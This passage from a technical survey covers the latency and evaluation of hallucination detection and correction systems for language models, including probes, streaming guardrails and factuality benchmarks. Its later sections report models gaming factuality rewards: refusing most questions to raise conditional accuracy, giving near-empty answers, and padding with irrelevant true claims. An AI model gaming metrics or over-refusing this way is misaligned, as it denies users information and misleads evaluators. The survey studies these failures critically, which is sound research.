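| Probe with rollback | Almost 0 | 1.6 s | 11.6 s |
| Second model reads each sentence | 4.0 s | 3.2 s | 17.2 s |
| Search for each sentence | 99.0 s | 3.2 s | 112.2 s |
| Probe, with a search only after an alarm | Almost 0 | 27.2 s | 37.2 s |

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained needs only about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model performs about 16 billion. The added time comes from the repairs. Searching only after an alarm saves 75 seconds compared with searching for every sentence, but the system never looks up the errors that the probe misses. At the 36% false-alarm rate in the 40-entity example, about 10 of the 27 seconds are wasted on true claims.

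An alarm saves time when it makes the system stop early. *ROM* (2026) describes a detector for overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning longer than it needs to. When the detector fires, the system goes back to a suitable boundary, inserts a cue and has the model give its answer. This cut the average time per problem from 172 to 108 seconds for Qwen3-8B and from 357 to 176 seconds for Gemma-4-12B, including detection and rollback. The savings were within 2 percentage points of those predicted from token counts alone, so monitoring took little time.

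### Measured times

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) gives timings for several small probes. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) timed detectors that check a finished answer against its source documents, including LettuceDetect and a probe that reads the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as that model processes the answer. The table compares these probes and detectors with systems from earlier sections. The A100 is a processor for data centers.

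| System | Setting and baseline | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Small probes | 4.33 s to generate an answer | 1.3 to 6.7 ms per answer (at most 0.15% extra) |
| DSVD, when no alarm occurs | Ordinary generation | About 5% extra |
| LEMON | Ordinary generation | Less than 8% extra |
| LettucePrevent, number rule | Same model without the rule; hardware not given | 5.3% to 9.0% extra |
| LettucePrevent, learned detector | Same model without the detector; hardware not given | 102%, 144% and 742% extra |
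| Monitoring Decoding | One A100 (80 GB), Llama-2-7B, one request at a time; greedy decoding takes 19.9 ms per token | 113.8 ms per token (5.7 times) |
| Four rival methods that sample or revise whole answers | Same as Monitoring Decoding | 9.2 to 15.9 times greedy decoding |
| Ever | GPT-3.5 Turbo; no time given for writing alone | 115 to 196 s per biography |
| RARR | Same as Ever | 211 s per biography |
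| Streaming-VR | Llama-3.1-8B as refiner; rewriting a whole rejected answer takes 5.98 s | 3.07 s per rejected answer (1.95 times faster) |
| LettuceDetect | One A100 (40 GB), finished answers | 53 to 81 ms per answer |
| Observer probe | One A100 (40 GB), finished answers | 60 to 198 ms per answer |

Some detectors that read internal states are slower. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares such detectors on TruthfulQA and reports times from 2 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds per prompt. The fastest had an AUROC of 0.615, the most accurate reached 0.751 in 111 milliseconds, and the slowest had 0.545. If a model takes 20 milliseconds to generate each token, running a 111-millisecond check after every token would make generation take more than six times as long.

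The time LettucePrevent adds depends heavily on the number of checks. In the Hugging Face post, Beccard attributes the extra time to the configuration, not the models. With Qwen and Mistral, generation took more than twice as long even though the system skipped many checks. With Llama-2, the only model the learned detector clearly helped, the system skipped none and added 72 seconds per text, so generation took 8.4 times as long. The number rule added between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds.

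*Monitoring Decoding* reports inconsistent speeds for its method. At 113.8 milliseconds per token, the system would produce 8.8 tokens per second, but the paper reports 19.0. That would mean about 53 milliseconds per token, or 2.6 times as long as greedy decoding takes. The time per token and throughput match for the other methods, and *Monitoring Decoding* is faster than its rivals by either figure. The test setup is also unclear, because a judge with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB at the usual 16-bit precision and would fit on a single 80 GB processor only in compressed form.

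Kang and colleagues don't report how long it takes to write a biography without Ever's checks, so the overhead can't be calculated. GPT-3.5 Turbo presumably needs only a few seconds, which would make Ever's loop many times slower. On biographies, the version without search was the slowest, at 196 seconds. Searching for each check took 142 seconds, and searching before writing as well took 115. A first draft based on search results contains fewer errors, so the loop probably had fewer sentences to rewrite. On HotpotQA, searching both before writing and for each check was again fastest (63 seconds), but the version without search (74) was faster than the one that searched only for its checks (87).

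### Why correcting single sentences takes less time

Streaming-VR saves time by rewriting less text. For answers that Mistral wrote from memory, rewriting only the rejected sentences took 69 new tokens on average, compared with 114 for rewriting the whole answer. Across the writing models that Ko and colleagues tested, the average saving was 39.8% on ASQA and 31.5% on their other question set.

The method calls the verifier more often, however. With n sentences, v seconds per verifier call and t seconds per rewritten token, the times are

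whole answer: v + 114 × t
sentence by sentence: n × v + 69 × t

Ko and colleagues argue that the method is always faster, assuming that a verifier call takes less time than generating one token. That assumption is doubtful, since the verifier has to read the text first, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. For a four-sentence answer, the method needs three extra verifier calls and saves 45 tokens, so it is faster as long as each call takes less time than generating 15 tokens.

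The measured speedup of 1.95 covers only the repair of rejected answers, with Llama as the refiner. Llama's rewrites barely improved the answers, and the GPT-4o version, which did improve them, has no published time. Ko and colleagues recommend running the writer, verifier and refiner at the same time, but they did not implement this. They estimate that under that arrangement the reader would wait only for the last sentence.

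Running all three at once would also conflict with the reason for correcting sentences early, because the model can't continue from a corrected sentence until the correction exists. It either waits, which removes most of the time saved, or writes ahead from the uncorrected sentence and may have to discard the result.

### Slow cases, shared processors and closed models

Some waits can be much longer than the average. With the learned detector on Llama-2, LettucePrevent's running time had a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and the slowest text took 251 seconds. Rollback systems have the same problem when they retry until something passes. At 20 milliseconds per step, a CoBa search that used all 2,000 of its steps would take 40 seconds, while an ordinary 200-token summary would take 4 seconds. A product that must respond quickly needs a limit on repair time as well as on the number of attempts.

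The timings for ROM and Monitoring Decoding come from tests with one request at a time, which is not how companies usually run models. The processor must read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but after reading them once it can compute a token for each of many users. With a single user, much of its arithmetic capacity is idle, so a system like DSVD can draft five continuations in little more time than one. On a busy server, the extra drafts take capacity from other users, so single-user tests can understate how much methods that generate many candidates slow generation.

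A second model also takes up memory that could hold other users' key-value caches. Ko and colleagues report about 16 GB for the Llama writer and 28 GB for the Mistral verifier. The verifier used more memory despite having fewer parameters, so it probably ran at 32-bit precision and could run at 16-bit in half the memory.

Many companies use models through an interface that returns only text, so they can't run a probe on the hidden states or crop the key-value cache. To resume from an earlier point in the answer, they have to send the prompt and the retained text again, which works only if the interface lets the model continue a partial answer.

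The observer probe avoids the first problem because the observer can read text from any source. The probe itself takes less than 0.5 milliseconds, and the observer's reading takes up nearly all the time. Combining the probe with LettuceDetect raised the AUROC to 0.924, from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone. Running both together on the same processor took 1.33 times as long as running the slower one alone. But Rathmayr and colleagues trained and tested the probe on finished answers, so its accuracy on half-written ones is unknown.

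### Holding words back or retracting them

A product that streams text can hold words in a buffer until it has checked them, or show them immediately and retract the wrong ones. Buffering delays the first word by the time it takes to fill the buffer and run the first check. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 10-token buffer takes 0.2 seconds to fill, a 20-token sentence takes 0.4 seconds and a 200-token passage takes 4 seconds.

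The buffer has to cover both the detector's delay and the length of the rollback. VGD needs to hold only the name of an object, while DSVD needs at least 10 tokens. The detectors in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* have average delays of 11.5 to 30.8 tokens, which is longer than many sentences, and a buffer as long as the average delay would be too short for the slower alarms. No fixed buffer is long enough for CoBa, which can roll back to the first word.

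After the first delay, readers may not notice the checks, because models usually write faster than people read. A person reads about four words per second, or five to six tokens, while the model in the example writes 50 tokens per second. If the interface reveals text at reading speed, the model soon gets ahead of the reader, and the system can use that time for repairs. The probe with a search after each alarm averages 13 tokens per second, still more than twice reading speed. The loop that searches for every sentence averages 4.5, so the reader would sometimes have to wait. The checks still delay people who skim and programs that need the complete answer as soon as possible.

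Showing text before checking it avoids the delay but exposes the reader to errors. Software can replace a word on a screen, but the reader may already have copied it or acted on it, and a voice assistant can't take back what it has said.

Products differ in their default settings. The documents below mostly concern general content filters, which involve the same choice as hallucination detectors. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* covers NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for checking model output. By default, the toolkit shows each passage of 200 tokens before checking it and ends the stream with an error message if the check fails. A developer can reverse the order, so users never see blocked text but wait longer for the first word. Each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous passage, so a sentence on the boundary isn't cut in half. With the suggested settings for faster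 response, 50 new tokens and 20 old ones, the system runs four times as many checks and rereads a larger share of the text.

Amazon's Bedrock service holds text back for checking by default. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, an asynchronous mode shows text immediately and blocks only what comes after a problem is found. This mode can't mask sensitive information, because the user would already have seen it. For Bedrock agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval between checks of 50 characters, or about a dozen tokens.

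AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes users' complaints that text from OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure service arrives slowly and in large pieces. Some users reported that switching the content filter to asynchronous mode solved the problem.

### Serving practice in 2026

vLLM is an open-source project for running language models on servers. In January, vLLM (2026) announced the first major release of its Semantic Router, a program that sits between users and models and includes hallucination detection. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes the detector, HaluGate, which checks an answer as follows:

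1. When a question arrives, a small classifier decides whether it calls for facts. A request for a poem skips the remaining steps.
2. The model calls any tools it needs, such as a database, and writes its answer.
3. The detector compares the answer with the tool results and marks unsupported tokens.
4. Another small model decides whether the tool results contradict each marked span, support it or leave it open. It removes supported spans from the list.

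In vLLM's example, a tool returns data showing that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 meters tall, but the model writes 1950 and 500 meters. HaluGate flags both errors. Depending on the configuration, the router then adds a warning to the technical header or the text, blocks the answer, or only records the problem. If the model used no tools, the router has nothing to compare the answer with and can only label it as unverified.

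HaluGate therefore checks the answer only after the model has finished writing it. The gateway settings in vLLM Semantic Router's *Streamed ExtProc and immediate responses* confirm this, since they buffer the model's response before passing it to the router. Blocking an answer keeps it from the user but saves no generation time. Detection is off by default, and vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection* explains how to turn it on for particular kinds of request.

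vLLM puts the added time at 76 milliseconds in the median case and 162 at the 99th percentile, without a graphics processor. Typical answers take 5 to 30 seconds to generate, so this is a small addition. But the two totals are simply the sums of the figures for each component, and they seem to assume short documents. The detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of context and 365 with 16,000. vLLM also credits the first classifier with a 72.2% gain in efficiency because about 35% of questions don't call for facts. If all questions took equally long to check, skipping 35% of them could save no more than 35% of the time.

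*TruthLens* (December 2025), a design proposal from vLLM Semantic Router, would have the model rewrite flagged answers. It estimates that adding a warning would take 15 to 35 milliseconds, repeated rewriting by the same model 200 to 500 milliseconds, and cross-checking by several models 1 to 3 seconds. These are planning figures, and the rewriting estimate looks far too low, because rewriting an answer takes about as long as writing it, which by vLLM's own account is at least 5 seconds.

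Other gateways can stop a stream but leave repairs to the customer's program. LangWatch can end a stream at a flagged passage, but its first version can't rewrite the passage, partly because model providers stream text in different formats. Portkey streams the answer and supplies the results of its checks, which the customer's program can use to retry or switch to another model. LettucePrevent's number rule, by contrast, works inside the generation loop. Developers can add it to a standard Hugging Face generation call, but only for models they run themselves.

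In the cost model, a retry after a block discards everything written so far. If the block comes at token 400 of the 500-token answer, the system has wasted 8 seconds and needs another 10 for the second attempt, which may also be blocked. With the detector from the 40-entity example, fewer than one answer in 20,000 would pass without an alarm. Blocking and retrying is therefore practical only with a detector that fires rarely.

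## Whether corrections add true content or only remove it

A system can raise an answer's precision by deleting a false claim or by replacing it with a true one. The reader learns something new only from the replacement, but a precision score doesn't show which edit the system made.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, report an extreme case of precision rising while the number of supported claims fell. They trained one Llama model with each of five published methods for making models more factual. These methods don't respond to alarms, but researchers score them with the same measures as correction systems. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. However, its biographies averaged three words and contained 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

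### How the common measures treat short answers

FActScore averages precision over the answers a model gives, so refusals don't count. Its published code also includes a penalty for short answers. If an answer has n facts, with n below 10, the code multiplies its precision by e^(1 − 10/n). An answer with five facts keeps 37% of its score, and an answer with one fact keeps almost nothing. But the penalty doesn't apply when a system cuts an answer from 40 facts to 10.

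F1@K, introduced with the LongFact questions, sets a target of K supported claims. If an answer has T claims and evidence supports S of them, then

precision = S / T
recall = min(1, S / K)
F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On this measure, FAITH's biographies score about 0.04 and the untrained model's 0.37. The measure's weakness is its dependence on K, which researchers often set to the median number of claims that a group of models produces. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different group can shift the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. Adding or removing supported claims beyond the first K also has no effect on recall.

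Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the right number of facts depends on the question and can't be inferred from what models write. They retrieve documents on each question, extract a list of reference facts and have a model rate each fact's importance. An answer's recall is the total importance of the listed facts it covers, divided by the total importance of all the listed facts. On LongFact questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 56% more claims per reference fact than GPT-4o-mini. Its precision was 10 points lower, and its recall, with all facts weighted equally, was only slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%).

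The absolute figures in this study look too low. No model's biographies exceeded 14.1% precision, probably because the retrieved documents covered little of what the models wrote. The reference lists for biographies had only about 11 facts each.

TruthfulQA's combined score for truth and information gives zero to "I have no comment", which is true but uninformative. In the tests in *Monitoring Decoding*, Integrative Decoding raised Gemma-2's share of true answers from 45.5% to 46.5%, but lowered its share of informative answers from 93.3% to 81.1% and its combined score from 43.6% to 36.5%. The information grade is a crude measure of completeness, because an answer with one relevant fact can pass as easily as an answer with ten.

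For short questions, conditional accuracy (the share of attempted questions answered correctly) should be reported with the attempt rate. Amatya and colleagues used 500 SimpleQA questions to test a published model trained with a method called KnowRL. Its conditional accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But it refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

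KnowRL's training reward helps explain such refusals. A correct answer scores 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of the training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the time. This did not happen in a run that followed the paper's full recipe.

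### Deleting or rewriting in the 40-entity example

In the 40-entity example, the detector flags on average 5.6 of the 8 false entities and 3.2 of the 32 true ones. If rewriting corrects half of the flagged false entities and makes a fifth of the flagged true ones false, it turns 2.8 false entities into true ones and 0.64 true entities into false ones. The table compares rewriting with deletion and with stopping at the first alarm, using the average counts as if they came from a single answer.

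| Response | True entities | False entities | Precision | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 8.0 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Delete flagged entities | 28.8 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Rewrite flagged entities | 34.2 | 5.8 | 85% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Stop at the first alarm | 3.3 | 0.3 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Deletion has higher precision, but rewriting leaves more than five additional true entities in the text. Deletion scores higher on F1@K when K is below about 31 and rewriting scores higher when K is above that, so which method ranks first depends on the choice of K.

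Rewriting leaves fewer true entities than doing nothing if the share of flagged errors it fixes is less than 0.57 times the share of flagged true entities it spoils. To match deletion, rewriting must fix a larger share of errors, and how much larger depends on the penalty for a false claim. The next table gives the smallest share rewriting must fix to match each alternative, if a true claim earns 1 point and a false claim loses 1 or 3.

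| Flagged truths spoiled | To match doing nothing | To match deletion, cost 1 | To match deletion, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 21% | 61% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 72% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% | 89% |
| 100% | 57% | 79% | Impossible |

Varshney and colleagues' search-based loop fixed 57.6% of false claims and spoiled 3.1% of true ones. At those rates, rewriting easily beats deletion if the penalty for a false claim is 1 point, because it then needs to fix only 23% of false claims. It narrowly loses if the penalty is 3 points, because it then needs to fix 62%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates when revising from memory, rewriting does about as well as doing nothing and worse than deletion at either penalty. Both pairs of rates come from other kinds of text, so they are only a rough guide.

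A system can also rewrite a flagged entity, check the result and delete it if the check fails. With a perfect final check and the rates from the first table, the answer would have the same 34.2 true entities as with rewriting alone, and the only false ones would be the 2.4 that the detector missed. Precision would be 93%, slightly better than with deletion alone. Real checks are imperfect, but this combination explains why the better evidence-backed systems drop so many of their own rewrites.

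### Which published gains are gains in true content

The table below compares the main systems on whether their corrections add true content or only remove it. For several of them, the researchers don't report the change in true content directly, but it can be worked out from published figures.

| System and test | Reported beside precision or error rate | Change in true content |
|---|---|---|
| Entity probe with stopping, SimpleQA | Attempt rate | Loses 46% to 71% of correct answers |
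| Chain-of-Verification, biographies | Facts per biography | Loses about half a true fact per biography |
| CoBa, summaries by Flan-T5 | Length | Unknown; the summaries did not get shorter |
| VGD at 10% false alarms, captions by LLaVA | Coverage and length | Almost none (coverage 51.0% → 50.8%) |
| Monitoring Decoding, TriviaQA | Not needed, since the score covers all questions | Gains 7 to 11 correct answers per 100 questions |
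| Varshney and colleagues' loop, articles | Fixed number of sentences per topic | Gains 33 true sentences per 100 |
| Ever, TriviaQA | Attempt rate | Gains 25 to 66 correct answers per 1,000 questions |
| Ever, biographies | Neither length nor number of claims | Unknown |
| Probe with retractions and corrections, long answers | Entities per answer | Unclear |
| Chakrabarti's intervention, long answers | Length and number of claims | Gains at least 13 true claims per 100 for Qwen3-8B |

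The clearest gains in true content come from systems that bring in outside knowledge, through search or a larger model. Methods that rely on the model's own knowledge mostly remove errors, though Chain-of-Verification also found more of the expected answers on questions that have several short answers.

The most important unknown is whether Ever added true claims to its biographies or only removed false ones, because its gain is among the largest in this literature. Kang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's factual precision rose from 71.8% to 94.5%. If the original biographies had 100 claims, Ever could have reached that score by deleting 24 false claims and adding nothing. If the total stayed at 100, it must have added about 23 true claims. Ever rewrites whole sentences when it finds no evidence for a detail, so some of the gain probably comes from dropping details.

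On Qampari's list questions, Ever removed wrong items but found almost no new correct ones. When it checked lists that GPT-3.5 had written from memory, their precision rose by about 10 points, but the share of expected answers they contained rose only from 11.6% to 11.8%. On TriviaQA, Ever did find new correct answers, so whether it adds true content can depend on the task.

Before any corrections were added to the text, the model trained by Prasad and colleagues made 10% fewer false claims than the original. It mentioned almost the same number of entities (63.4 and 63.6 per answer), so the improvement can't come from writing less. In a blind comparison of completeness and accuracy, a judging model chose the trained model's answers about half the time (50.9%).

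The full system cut false claims by 58% and reduced the number of entities to 59.1. The original model made about 15 unsupported claims per answer in the data used to train the probes. If the test answers were similar, the system removed eight or nine of these claims per answer, roughly twice the drop in entities. True content may therefore have replaced some of them. But the 58% includes successful retractions, which don't supply a fact and were more common than successful corrections.

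The best reporting is on image systems, because their benchmarks list the objects in each picture. Yang and colleagues compared VGD with OWL, a method that adjusts the model's attention as it writes. On one benchmark, both reduced the share of absent objects to 4.4%, but OWL's captions covered only 34.9% of the objects in the pictures, while VGD's covered 50.8%. On short captions, OWL had the lower error rate. Of the captions that could contain a checkable error, 7.5% had one, against 7.9% for VGD. OWL did so by cutting the average caption from 12.4 words to 8 and leaving 174 of the 4,500 captions empty.

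VGD's steady coverage means that false objects disappeared and no true ones took their place. Its captions stayed as long as before, so the model replaced the false objects with other text. These benchmarks count only objects, so they would not detect a wrong color or position in the new text.

### True claims that don't help

Counting true claims prevents a system from scoring well by writing less, but a model can then score well by padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the source of FactGRPO, another of the five training methods, describes training a model with a reward for precision alone. Precision rose by 24.7 points and the number of supported claims also rose, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

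Adding a reward for detail further raised precision and the number of supported claims, but the preference rate fell to 36.9%. The model had filled its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. When the researchers rewarded precision and relevance together, precision still rose by 23.1 points, the answers contained 23% more supported claims, and the judge preferred them 54.4% of the time.

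Amatya and colleagues found the same kind of padding in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote at length, and in the untrained model's answers too. When they counted only relevant claims, precision dropped by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual requests. In a shared test, none of the five methods clearly improved on the untrained model, apart from FAITH's near-empty biographies and a gain of 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1@K for relevant claims. They trained FactGRPO for only about a tenth as long as the original researchers did, so their test is weak evidence against the original FactGRPO result.

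*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models rewarded for accuracy learned to avoid hallucinations by putting less information in their answers, until the researchers added countermeasures. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the reverse problem with rewards for coverage, which an answer can earn by including every required point even if it also contains a lot of poor material. Its solution is to count a passage toward precision only if it is both correct and necessary, and to reward the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

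The same incentives apply to a correction system even without training. When a model has to replace a doubtful date, "He had a long career" is a safe choice, and an evaluator that checks only whether claims are true will count it as a successful repair.

### Errors in automatic fact-checkers

All of these measures depend on a program that decides which claims are true. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies, and compared their majority verdicts with those of three automatic checkers.

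| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per fact | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Zhao and colleagues, who developed BAFE, attribute FActScore's low agreement mainly to its narrow evidence. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects the claim because the director's name is on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's.

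This kind of error favors some corrections over others. If a system deletes an obscure true detail or replaces it with something from the subject's Wikipedia page, its FActScore rises although the text is no more accurate.

Amatya and colleagues checked a different program, VeriScore, which searches the web for each claim. It agreed with two human annotators on 84% of 300 claims. When the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. At those rates, the untrained model's biographies would be about 57% accurate (0.97 × 35.1% + 0.35 × 64.9%) instead of the measured 35%. This estimate is rough, because claims on which people agree may be easier to judge.

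The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. How empty answers are scored can matter even more. On general factual requests, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when answers with no claims scored zero and 78.1% when those answers were excluded.

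### When the detector resembles the evaluator

An evaluator's random mistakes obscure the difference between two systems, while mistakes it shares with the detector exaggerate the benefit of correction. In the 40-entity example, suppose the evaluator judges every entity exactly as the detector does. Before correction, it accepts the 31.2 unflagged entities and reports a precision of 78%. After the system deletes the flagged entities, the evaluator reports 100%. Precision actually rises from 80% to 92%, and part of the reported gain comes from deleting 3.2 true entities that the evaluator wrongly judged false.

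No published system has an evaluator this close to its detector, but several come closer than they should. Ever used GPT-3.5 with search results to judge each claim in GPT-3.5's biographies, and the evaluator, FActScore, used ChatGPT with retrieved Wikipedia text. Obeso and colleagues labelled the probe's training and test data with the same procedure. Prasad and colleagues used the same prompts and tools in training and evaluation, which they acknowledge makes most labels consistent by construction, though they also audited labels by hand.

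### A fair test

A convincing test of a correction system would start when the alarm fires. The program can save the key-value cache at that point and continue twice, once with the correction and once without. Both versions then have the same beginning, so any difference between them comes from the correction or from chance, and repeated runs would average out the effect of chance.

For every flagged claim, the researchers would record which of six things happened:

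- A true claim stayed true.
- A true claim became false.
- A true claim disappeared or lost a detail.
- A false claim became true.
- A false claim disappeared.
- A false claim gave way to another false claim.

The net gain in true content at the flagged points is the number of false claims that became true minus the number of true claims that became false or disappeared. Counting claims in the rest of the corrected and uncorrected versions would show whether the correction also improved what the model wrote next. Few existing studies separate these outcomes. Varshney and colleagues came close by measuring how many true sentences their loop spoiled.

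The comparison also needs a baseline that just writes less. Because precision falls as answers get longer, a system that shortens text can seem to correct it. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect on descriptions of things such as viruses, where GPT-4o's precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. A system that shortened the 500-word descriptions to 100 words could therefore lower the error rate by over a third without detecting any errors. To create a baseline, researchers can ask the uncorrected model for an answer with the same number of claims as the corrected one, or trim the original to that number. If the corrected answer has no more true claims than the baseline, the detector has done no better than a length limit.

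A second baseline, with the same number of alarms raised at random places, would show how much of the result is due to the detector. In the 40-entity example, deleting 8.8 random entities leaves 25 true ones, while deleting the flagged ones leaves 28.8. Rewriting 8.8 random entities, with the same fix and spoil rates as before, loses about half a true entity on average, while rewriting the flagged ones gains 2.2.

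The evaluator should use a different model family and different evidence from the detector, and people should check a sample of both the claims it accepts and the claims it rejects. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts, abstention rates and scores that leave out irrelevant claims.

They also show why the researchers should score all versions of an answer together. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. When SAFE scored one unchanged model twice on 64 questions, the results differed by 1.5 points, with a margin of error that reached 5 points. A published model trained with FactAlign beat its original by 2.7 points when the two were scored separately, which was within that margin. When Amatya and colleagues scored both models on the same 190 questions in a single session, the gain was again 2.7 points, but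 the margin of error ran from 1.3 to 4.2 points and excluded zero.
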